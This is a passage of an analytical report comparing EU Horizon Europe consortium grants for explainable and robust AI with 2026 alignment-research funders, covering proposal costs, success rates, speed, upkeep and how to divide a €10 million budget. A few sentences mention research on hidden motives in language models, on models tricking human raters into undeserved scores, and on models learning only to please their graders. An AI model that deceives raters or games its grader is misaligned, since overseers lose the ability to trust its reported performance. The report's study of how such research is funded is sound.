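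| 19 October 2023 | The Commission says it intends to cancel the topic | GPT-4 has been out for seven months |
| 15 November 2023 | The Commission cancels it on the day it was due to open | |
| 18 April 2024 | The Commission publishes a new version, with €15 million | |
| 23 April 2024 | Applications open | |
| 18 September 2024 | Applications close | OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, six days earlier |
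| December 2024 | The Commission expects to announce the results | |
| 7 May 2025 | A partner announces AIXPERT's grant | OpenAI's o3 has been out for three weeks |
| 1 June 2025 | AIXPERT and RobustifAI start | |
| 31 May 2028 | Both are due to end | |

The earliest date is from the tender site DevelopmentAid, and the cancellation notices are on Ideal-ist's page for the old topic. The University of Groningen announced the grant in *Christos Emmanouilidis receives funding for collaborative EU research project* (2025). AIXPERT's start and end dates are from ILSP's *AIXPERT*, and RobustifAI's start date and 36-month length are from the Hebrew University (2025).

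Research began almost two and a half years after the original text was first published, by which time GPT-4, o1 and o3 had all appeared. The text will be nearly five and a half years old when the projects end.

The Commission gave a sensible reason for the cancellation, saying it wanted topics better suited to the rapid changes in AI, possibly including generative AI and foundation models. The rewrite moved the deadline from 19 March to 18 September 2024 and halved the topic's budget, although the new call also had money for other AI research.

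The Commission made modest changes to the text. In the new version on CORDIS, it added a paragraph on generative AI, mentioned generative models under both expected outcomes and extended the list of possible methods. Most of the rest stayed the same, including the technology readiness levels (TRLs). Researchers still had to start at TRL 2–3, with a formulated concept or an experimental proof of it, and reach TRL 4–5.

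Under the CORDIS text of the cancelled topic, applicants could already choose methods the Commission had not listed, so a consortium could have proposed research on language models without any rewrite of the topic. The Commission presumably expected few would, because applicants propose what the topic mentions. Less detailed topics would go out of date more slowly.

The selection was not unusually slow. In this case, the research began 256 days after the deadline. The Commission aims to sign grants within 245 days of the deadline, allowing 153 days to choose the winners and 92 to prepare the contract. The average for the part of Horizon Europe that funds most large consortia is 244 days. One applicant in a similar programme complained that "the context and even the technologies can change a lot" in such a period.

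Consortia had about as long to apply in a later €132 million call as they did in 2024. According to Ideal-ist, the call was open from 6 May to 2 October 2025. Five months is plenty of time for an experienced coordinator, but a newcomer who has to find a dozen partners in several countries may need all of it.

### What it costs to compete

Grant competitions have a hidden cost because applicants also spend money on proposals that lose. The cost of the competition per grant is the cost of one proposal divided by the success rate. If a proposal costs €20,000 and one in five wins, applicants spend €100,000 for every grant awarded.

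The European Commission estimated that an average proposal costs €21,000 to €32,000, based on a survey of more than 17,000 applicants. The average success rate is 16.4%, according to Science|Business. Applicants therefore spend about €128,000 to €195,000 per grant awarded, or 4–7% of the average grant of about €2.9 million. The Commission's own estimate, calculated differently, is €34,000 to €50,000 for every million euros of spending, or 3.4–5%.

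That average includes many proposals from a single applicant. A large consortium pays much more, as the example of a coordinator and 16 partners shows:

1. A coordinator of a research and innovation action typically spends 46 to 55 days on the proposal.
2. Each partner typically spends 16 to 25 days, so 16 partners spend 256 to 400.
3. The total is 302 to 455 days.
4. At €5,500 a month, a working day costs about €307, so the proposal costs about €93,000 to €140,000.

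Three of the 131 proposals for the topic "Explainable and Robust AI" won funding, a success rate of 2.3%. The table compares that topic with three other cases. For ERC starting grants, which go to early-career researchers, the calculation uses a normal maximum grant of €1.5 million and the 36 to 45 days a single applicant typically spends on a proposal. Business Finland (2026) lists 400 successful proposals out of 2,628 for the 2023 round.

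| Competition | Cost per proposal | Success rate | Cost per grant | Share of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe average | €21,000–32,000 | 16.4% | €128,000–195,000 | 4–7% |
| 17 organisations, average success rate | €93,000–140,000 | 16.4% | €565,000–852,000 | 8–11% |
| 17 organisations, "Explainable and Robust AI" | €93,000–140,000 | 2.3% | €4.0–6.1 million | 54–81% |
| ERC starting grants, 2023 | €11,000–14,000 | 15.2% | €73,000–91,000 | 5–6% |

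On these assumptions, the 131 consortia together spent €12–18 million to compete for a topic with a published budget of €15 million. The estimate is rough because it adds up typical values from a survey and assumes all the consortia were as large as AIXPERT. With nine organisations each, the cost would fall to 31–46% of the grant. Losing teams can also reuse parts of a proposal, and some will have found partners or ideas they keep. Even if half of the work was useful later, competing would still have taken a lot of research time.

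This topic was an extreme case. In the same call, two of 27 proposals won under one topic, and one of two won under another. Across Horizon Europe from 2021 to 2024, 54% of eligible proposals passed the quality threshold, but the Commission could fund only about 30% of those, according to Agence Europe's *Interest in Horizon Europe framework programme remained strong*. Funding the rest would have cost another €81.7 billion.

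Applicants seem to mind their odds of winning more than the work of applying. In the European Commission's survey, 17% thought the effort was disproportionate to the size of the grant, while 40% thought it was disproportionate to their chances of winning. Coordinators of successful proposals had typically spent more time on them than other coordinators had. This gives every applicant a reason to spend more time, although the number of grants stays the same.

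### The same names again

Some organisations were winning funding repeatedly from early in the framework programmes. In *Unveiling the Texture of a European Research Area*, Breschi and Cusmano (2004) used network analysis to map which organisations had worked together on projects in the third and fourth programmes, during the 1990s. They found a dense network around a large "oligarchic core", which became more central and better connected between the two programmes.

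Scoring helps explain the pattern. An organisation that has run five projects can show experience under the implementation criterion, knows what reviewers expect and has former partners to call, so each grant improves its chances of winning the next. But the core may also consist of the best research groups, which would win repeatedly in a fair competition. Breschi and Cusmano's map shows only who worked with whom, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

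In an experiment covering 16 two-stage calls, the European Commission had experts judge about 2,100 first-stage proposals without knowing who had written them. It then compared how countries with weaker research systems, which it calls "widening" countries, did in these calls and in similar calls where the experts could see the applicants' names.

| | Share of participants in submitted proposals | Share in selected proposals |
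|---|---|---|
| Names hidden | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Names visible | 19.1% | 17.3% |

These countries lost less ground when partners' names were hidden. That fits the idea that a famous name helps, but the difference is small, and the Commission did not assign calls to the two groups at random. Names are also hard to hide because a consortium's proposal has to explain why its partners can do the work. Officials complained about the time they spent searching proposals for indirect clues to who the partners were.

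### Whether collaboration makes researchers more productive

*Funding Incentives, Collaborative Dynamics and Scientific Productivity* (Defazio, Lockett and Wright, 2009), the best-known study of this question, followed 294 researchers in 39 EU-funded networks over 15 years. It compared their publications and collaboration before, during and after the grant.

Funding was associated with higher productivity overall, but collaboration within the networks was only weakly associated with it. Researchers who collaborated more with their network published significantly more after the grant, but not during it.

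One explanation is that researchers form partnerships to win the money, then drop the unhelpful ones and keep the rest. If so, a funder that counts joint papers during a project will miss most of the benefit, and the low share of joint papers in TAILOR's first 18 months is weak evidence about its lasting effect. The other explanation is that productive researchers may be better at keeping collaborators, so the later link would exist even if the collaboration added nothing.

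### ERC grants and consortia

ERC grants avoid many of these incentives because researchers choose their own subject and compete on scientific excellence alone. Applicants don't need foreign partners, industrial pilots or communication specialists. The two types of grant are otherwise more similar than critics of consortia might expect, and they can be compared using the European Commission's figures.

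| | ERC grants | Consortium grants |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to prepare a proposal | 36–45 days for a single applicant | 46–55 days for the coordinator, 16–25 for each partner |
| From deadline to signed grant | 388 days for starting grants in 2022 | 244 days on average |
| Typical administrative costs | 6–10% | 6–10%, but 11–15% for coordinators |
| Effort out of proportion to the chance of winning | About 50% of applicants agree | 40% of all Horizon Europe applicants agree |

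The ERC takes nearly five months longer to choose projects and sign grants, but it can still be faster for a new subject because applicants don't have to wait for the Commission to write a topic. A researcher who became interested in language models in December 2022 could have applied in the next suitable ERC round. Once the grant begins, one lead researcher can also change direction more easily than 17 organisations.

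The results of ERC grants and consortia are much harder to compare. The ERC work looks stronger on methods. FUN2MODEL's researchers produced new ways to prove what small networks do, and of the known projects, Control-LM comes closest to studying hidden motives in language models. But ERC panels choose people with outstanding records, who would probably have done good work on any grant. Consortia also include companies and hospitals whose staff are not paid to publish, so counting papers or citations would make consortia look worse even if these partners did their jobs perfectly.

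Some work was also funded by both types of grant. The papers on PREMAP and the improved version of LORE acknowledge both ERC and consortium grants, so crediting them to one type would be arbitrary. A fairer test would follow researchers who applied for both types and won only one, or compare applicants who narrowly won funding in each scheme with those who narrowly missed it. Neither test would show which type is better for society, since a hospital pilot and a theorem have different purposes.

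### The case for consortia

For many partners, the realistic alternative to a consortium is having no part in the research at all, though critics often compare consortia with an ideal laboratory on the same budget. AIXPERT's coordinator is in Greece, and one of its partners is in Cyprus. Widening countries have received about 15% of the Horizon Europe money that goes to EU members, up from 9% under Horizon 2020. A competition based only on past publications would favour universities that are already strong and give researchers elsewhere more reason to leave.

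However, a share of the money does not by itself build research capacity. A partner that only runs a pilot may learn little about the underlying method. A weaker institution benefits more when it supervises doctoral students jointly with a stronger one, because the skills remain after the grant ends.

Consortia can also bring together people who would otherwise not meet. In RobustifAI, university researchers work with aerospace, rail and robotics companies on systems in which people and machines share control. An academic group could invent a robustness test by itself, but it might not know which failures worry an aircraft engineer. The obligation to include users is valuable when researchers need to know whether anyone can use the result, although it is irritating when the research is purely mathematical.

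Defazio and colleagues' findings support the claim about lasting ties, but only for researchers who published. ELLIS is a more visible example. Its doctoral programme depends on trust between supervisors in different countries, and EU networks paid for some of the meetings where they got to know one another. Short grants to isolated groups would have been a poor way to build that trust.

These arguments are strongest for training, shared tests and trials with real users, and weaker for an uncertain idea that three people in one building could check in six months. The consortium model has no quick way to pay for such an idea, even if checking it would cost less than writing the proposal.

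### Lump sums

Since Horizon 2020, the Commission has been replacing some financial reporting with lump sums. Partners agree in advance on a price for each work package, a group of related tasks, and receive it when they have done the work, without reporting their actual costs.

By January 2025 the Commission had signed 1,582 lump-sum grants worth about €3 billion under Horizon Europe. It estimates that each partner saves 6 to 8 working days per reporting period, so a consortium of eight with two reporting periods would save 96 to 128 days. Across all these grants, the savings are worth 1.6–2.1% of the funding. In a separate survey, 65% of users thought lump sums reduced administration, and 70% thought they helped people concentrate on the content.

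One in five lump-sum recipients in a 2024 survey still carried out all the financial tasks that lump-sum funding had made unnecessary, sometimes because their own institution required it.

Lump sums also change what partners can sensibly promise. Payment depends on doing the planned work, not on getting a positive result, so partners should still be paid for an experiment that fails. But a work package that depends on a difficult step elsewhere in the project is a financial risk. Partners can reduce that risk by dividing the project into smaller packages that each partner can finish alone. Several research organisations warned the Commission about artificial work plans and about large groups sharing liability for one weak partner.

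So far the Commission's data give little support to the second worry. The Commission had reduced payments by less than 1% in the lump-sum grants that had ended. Those were mostly early and fairly small projects, though, and the reduction may be low partly because partners promised only tasks they were sure they could complete.

### The programme from 2028

The Commission plans to use lump sums for half of its annual call budget by 2027, and they are likely to play a large part in the next programme. That programme's proposed budget of €175 billion for 2028–2034 is 83% more than Horizon Europe's at adoption, before adjusting for inflation. If the number and size of proposals stayed the same, the average success rate would rise from 16.4% to about 30%, and the cost of competition per grant would fall by almost half.

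But more money will probably attract more applicants. Crowdhelix's *Horizon Europe*, from a company that helps organisations find research partners, predicts tougher competition. If applications also rose by 83%, the success rate would not improve. The total cost of applying, which the Commission expects to reach €3.0–4.4 billion for Horizon Europe, would grow to about €5.5–8.1 billion.

AI may add to the pressure by making polished proposals easier to write. If each application took half the effort and organisations submitted twice as many, they would spend the same amount of time, each application would have half the chance of winning, and the experts would have twice as much to read. The experts could also infer less about a team from how well its proposal was written. In a topic where only perfect scores win, they would have even less to go on when choosing between the best proposals.

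## What could funders of alignment research learn from it?

Funders specialising in alignment already avoid much of the paperwork and delay of consortium grants. They can learn more from the EU's record about the later work of maintaining software, training the next researchers and finding out whether the research was useful.

### Four funders in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund that is also backed by other governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Applicants first submit up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Shortlisted applicants then spend about a month improving their proposals with an adviser from the institute, who has no say in the final decision. In the first round, the institute received more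 than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, as it reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research. The stated aim of its *Safeguarded AI* programme is to help AI agents produce software and models with mathematical guarantees. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, offers £20 million for three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs and one independent team to try to break it.

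Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of the four. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, is four times the planned budget for the entire open call described in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025).

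Schmidt Sciences, another American philanthropic funder, prefers proposals from several laboratories working together. It also offers computing and help from software engineers.

| | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI | Coefficient Giving | Schmidt Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Over £27 million in the first round | £59 million | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | No total in the 2026 call |
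| Size of grant | £50,000–£1 million | About £2.5–3.5 million per building team | $50,000–$5 million in the 2025 call, up to $160 million outside it | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above |
| First application | 1,200 words | 5 pages | 300 words | No length in the call |
| Decision | Planned 8–10 weeks after the deadline | Planned 30 days after the deadline | About two months after the full proposal | "Summer 2026", after a May deadline |
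| Length of project | 6–24 months | 10–15 months | Typically 6–24 months | 1–3 years |

The Commission allows 153 days to choose the winners of a consortium call, more than twice as long as the Alignment Project planned. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for his institute.

A funder can decide quickly and still award an inflexible grant. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears against milestones. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). ARIA's security teams choose a new target every eight weeks, with the agency's approval. Coefficient Giving made $52 million of Resolution's grant depend on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M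 grant from Coefficient Giving*. In its call, Schmidt Sciences gives no rules for changing a project but asks applicants to explain what they would learn if the project failed.

The funders also judge results differently. The Alignment Project compares a final report with the agreed outcomes, much as the EU does. ARIA has its independent team attack each new piece of software for a week, and considers adoption by outside users the programme's ultimate test. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that Coefficient Giving's staff often forecast what a grant will achieve, such as a 70% chance of reaching a milestone within a year, and check the forecast later. Schmidt Sciences describes no evaluation of results in its call.

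### Single teams for questions, consortia for training

The EU's record gives only weak evidence that single teams are better at open scientific questions. Groups with ERC grants produced some of the strongest EU-funded methods, but they might have done so with any grant. The more convincing argument for single teams is that one laboratory can drop a failing idea much faster than 17 partners can.

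A single team can also be too small. Resolution argues that rigorous alignment research needs a critical mass of people in several related areas who work in close contact and have plenty of computing power. Few university groups could provide that. Coefficient Giving responded by funding one large organisation, which the EU's consortium rules would not have allowed.

The evidence for shared projects is better, at least for doctoral training. The ELLIS PhD programme needed supervisors in many countries, and an EU network helped organise it at a low cost per student. The case is weaker for benchmarks. ELSA's consortium ran a useful platform, but Coefficient Giving also supports benchmarks through a single organisation, Epoch AI, which it is giving $68 million over three years. A benchmark needs many users and a reliable owner, but it needs many partners mainly when they hold different parts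 of the data, as hospitals do.

### Paying for upkeep

EU funding for projects' shared tools often ended just as outsiders could start using them, as happened with ELSA's benchmarks and TAILOR's handbook. These cases are good evidence that project funding fails to cover upkeep, but weaker evidence that this did harm, because nobody has published figures on how many people relied on the tools.

The Alignment Project could run into the same problem. It funds projects for up to two years and doesn't cover equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends. Resolution has a small budget for grants to others and plans to spend part of it on the shared infrastructure it depends on. This approach is promising because users know which tools they would miss.

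The best objection is that most research software is not worth maintaining. GP-GOMEA, the formula-evolving algorithm, is still used because CWI maintains it, but few people would miss an abandoned prototype. A funder could wait until a tool has users outside the team that built it, then offer a small yearly sum. This would cost far less than adding three years of maintenance to every grant.

### Checking who used the results

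Two to five years after a grant ends, funders should check whether its results are being used. There is strong evidence that they won't know otherwise, since the European auditors found this gap in Horizon 2020. There is less evidence that knowing leads to better grants, because the Commission has only recently started to ask about use.

Coefficient Giving has had the same problem. It originally expected to publish an in-depth review of every grant, but Davis (2018) explained that this made less sense for "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures in the hope of a few great successes. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger said he had struggled for years to describe the organisation's track record clearly. Staff then put together a short summary of its biggest wins.

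Davis has a point, because detailed reports on twenty ordinary grants may teach a funder less than one careful study of a success. But a list of successes can't show how often grants succeed, or whether the winners needed the money. Both British funders raise this second question, known as additionality, in advance. The AI Security Institute, in *Grants*, asks applicants to its smaller Challenge Fund for research that would not otherwise happen. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, writes that an ARIA programme should pursue something unlikely to be achieved without the agency. Neither condition replaces a check afterwards, since every applicant has a reason to say the grant is essential.

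The Alignment Project already has a useful comparison group in the 41 applicants it shortlisted but did not fund. Spending two days per team in 2029 to look for results from all 101 shortlisted teams would cost about €62,000 at the staff rate the Commission uses. One round has too few teams to show whether the grants caused any difference in results, but several rounds together might.

### Short proposals in two stages

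The strongest of these lessons is that first applications should be short. If an opening statement takes two days to write and a full proposal takes ten, the Alignment Project's 800 applicants, 101 of whom were shortlisted to write full proposals, would have spent 2,610 days in total, or about 44 per grant. If all 800 had written full proposals, they would have spent 8,000 days, or about 133 per grant. By comparison, 131 consortia wrote full proposals for three grants under the EU's topic on explainable and robust AI.

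The Commission already runs some two-stage calls, so public rules allow them. Their main drawback is that reviewers who read only 300 or 1,200 words may rely more on the applicant's name. The risk is greater when a grant starts with a conversation, because an unknown researcher may never get one. Coefficient Giving now normally requires active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated the grant, so one person's contacts and tastes can matter a great deal. Hiding applicants' names in the first stage, as the Commission has tried, would help a little.

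The EU's record shows that short application forms save time, but not that they select better research. The Alignment Project also gives no individual feedback to applicants who miss the shortlist, so 700 groups had little help improving their next proposal.

### Calls that can change

The EU's topic on explainable and robust AI was two and a half years old when research began, which is strong evidence that detailed calls go out of date quickly in this field. ARIA reacted faster when one of its plans became outdated. According to ARIA, it had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop specialised AI, and paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, recalled that he had expected to choose none of them because he thought frontier models would soon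 have many of the same abilities. A colleague suggested stopping the selection at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

ARIA's freedom to change course was a risk for applicants, who had prepared for a competition that nobody won. ARIA reduced the harm to them by paying for their proposals in advance. When it later dropped a call on uses such as energy networks, it let existing projects finish. Any funder that wants to change course this late should do both.

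A funder can keep its topics open and still be specific. In 2025, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, including whether models trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores. It marked the topics it most wanted, told applicants which ones had a higher bar, and accepted ideas outside the list. A funder can therefore name an urgent question without prescribing the method, and rewrite the list every year. The drawback is that very different proposals are hard to compare fairly, though this matters less to a funder giving 60 grants than to one giving three.

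### A route into guidance and standards

Projects had the most influence on official texts when researchers knew early who would use their work, as RoboLaw's researchers and Dainow and Brey did. This is moderate evidence for planning early, but it comes from only a few cases.

The AI Security Institute can use its grantees' work unusually directly, in its own tests of models. ARIA introduces its security teams to operators of critical infrastructure, who can say whether a proof covers the failures they worry about. Other funders could pay a researcher to join a standards committee for a year or two after the project, when the researcher has results to contribute.

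Standardising too early could be harmful. No method can yet reliably show that a model has not just learned to produce whatever its grader rates highly, so a compulsory test might reward developers for passing it without making anyone safer. Early planning should therefore involve getting to know the standards committee and its timetable, without promising it a clause for the standard. Funders' rules can also restrict policy work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call managed by Schmidt Sciences, bars efforts to influence legislation. RoboLaw's researchers might have had trouble charging their work with Parliament to such a grant.

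### What the EU does more of

**Funders could give universities steadier support.** A researcher who misses one EU call can expect others, because the budget runs for seven years. The Alignment Project announced that its next round would open in summer 2026. Its website, *The Alignment Project*, later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute that runs it expects to offer other academic grants. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for work on AI for forecasting and announced 18 days later that it was closing its forecasting fund, according to its *Request for Proposals*. It kept reviewing the proposals but expected to fund fewer of them.

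Philanthropic money also depends on the companies whose models the researchers study. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public, but Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. One commenter suggested that safety funding would then matter less. That might be true of work on the next generation of models, but university students halfway through their degrees would still need funding.

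These funders do support universities. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists Schmidt Sciences awards of $500,000 to three of its researchers and $92,364 to another. Open Philanthropy offered start-up money for new academic laboratories. But a university can't easily promise a doctoral student four years of work with one-off grants. The case for steadier support is fairly strong, though such support can also continue after a subject has stopped being useful.

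**Wide geography.** The Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences are more open than the EU in that they accept applicants from around the world, but the EU does more to include countries with weaker research systems. It is uncertain whether doing the same would improve alignment research, and a funder that expects very powerful AI within a few years might reasonably choose the teams that can start soonest. Joint doctoral supervision is a simple compromise because it doesn't require every project to have partners in several countries.

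Funders of alignment research could publish a short summary of each project's results, including failures. This would take little effort and stop other teams from repeating the failures. CORDIS has many gaps, but anyone can use it to compare TRUST-AI's planned results with its reported ones. The AI Security Institute publishes a list of its grantees and requires a final report, but its guidance doesn't say that the reports will be made public. Some security findings would have to stay confidential, but few projects would need to hide everything.

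Alignment funders also support scholars from non-technical fields such as law and philosophy, but EU projects more often put them in the same consortium as the engineers. ARIA says it funded six teams, with backgrounds including law, economics and philosophy, to connect its technical work with society's values. The Alignment Project accepts non-technical proposals, and its grantees include economists from Yale and MIT. Working together in a consortium can reveal problems early, but an ethics adviser did not stop iBorderCtrl. The evidence for making such partnerships compulsory is weak.

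### Dividing €10 million

To get some lasting results, a funder with €10 million for alignment research could begin with 13 single-team grants, one shared project for benchmarks and doctoral training, and a reserve for later.

| Use | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Single-team grants | 13 × €500,000 | €6.5 million |
| Shared project: benchmark engineers | 2 people × 60 months × €5,500 | €0.66 million |
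| Shared project: computing and new tests | Fixed sum | €0.44 million |
| Shared project: exchanges and summer schools | 100 students × €10,000 | €1.0 million |
| Shared project: coordination | Fixed sum | €0.4 million |
| Reserve: upkeep of tools with outside users | 5 tools × 3 years × €50,000 | €0.75 million |
| Reserve: follow-up study and standards work | Fixed sum | €0.25 million |
| Total | | €10 million |

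If a third of each single-team grant goes on computing and overheads, the rest pays two researchers for about two and a half years. A consortium of 17 sharing the whole €10 million would have slightly more per member, about €588,000. But separate grants let 13 groups follow their own ideas, and one group's failure does not hold up the rest.

Other funders' plans could change the budget split most. Coefficient Giving expects to commit many times this budget in 2026 alone. If Coefficient Giving would support most of the 13 teams anyway, spending €6.5 million on them would add little, and the funder could make seven grants instead of 13 and move €3 million to training and upkeep. Coefficient Giving also reports more promising projects than people to work on them, which is another reason to fund training.

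But a doctoral student who starts in 2027 may not finish until 2031, so a funder that expects the decisive years to come before then should spend less on students and more on experienced researchers.

Computing costs could also make a €500,000 grant far too small. ARIA expects its security teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. At that rate, a team would use up its grant during the third cycle even if it paid no salaries. For experiments on large models, three or four grants of about €2 million would make more sense. If a suitable benchmark already exists, the funder should pay its owner to expand it instead of funding a new one.

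### Where the comparison fails

The framework programmes also aim to connect researchers across borders, support European industry and strengthen weaker research systems. A pilot project that teaches a regional hospital to test AI could succeed by those standards without producing anything useful for alignment. Judging the programmes only by their research results makes the EU's method look more wasteful than it was.

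The Commission also has to treat applicants equally under published rules, and an applicant or politician can take its agencies to court. Coefficient Giving can back someone after a good conversation. These legal constraints explain some of the difference in speed, but not all, since ARIA and the AI Security Institute also spend public money and do it more quickly.

The alignment funders' own methods are largely untested. Most of the Alignment Project's grants are too recent to judge, and ARIA's security teams only began work in September 2026. It will take several years to learn whether quick decisions and short proposals lead to better research.
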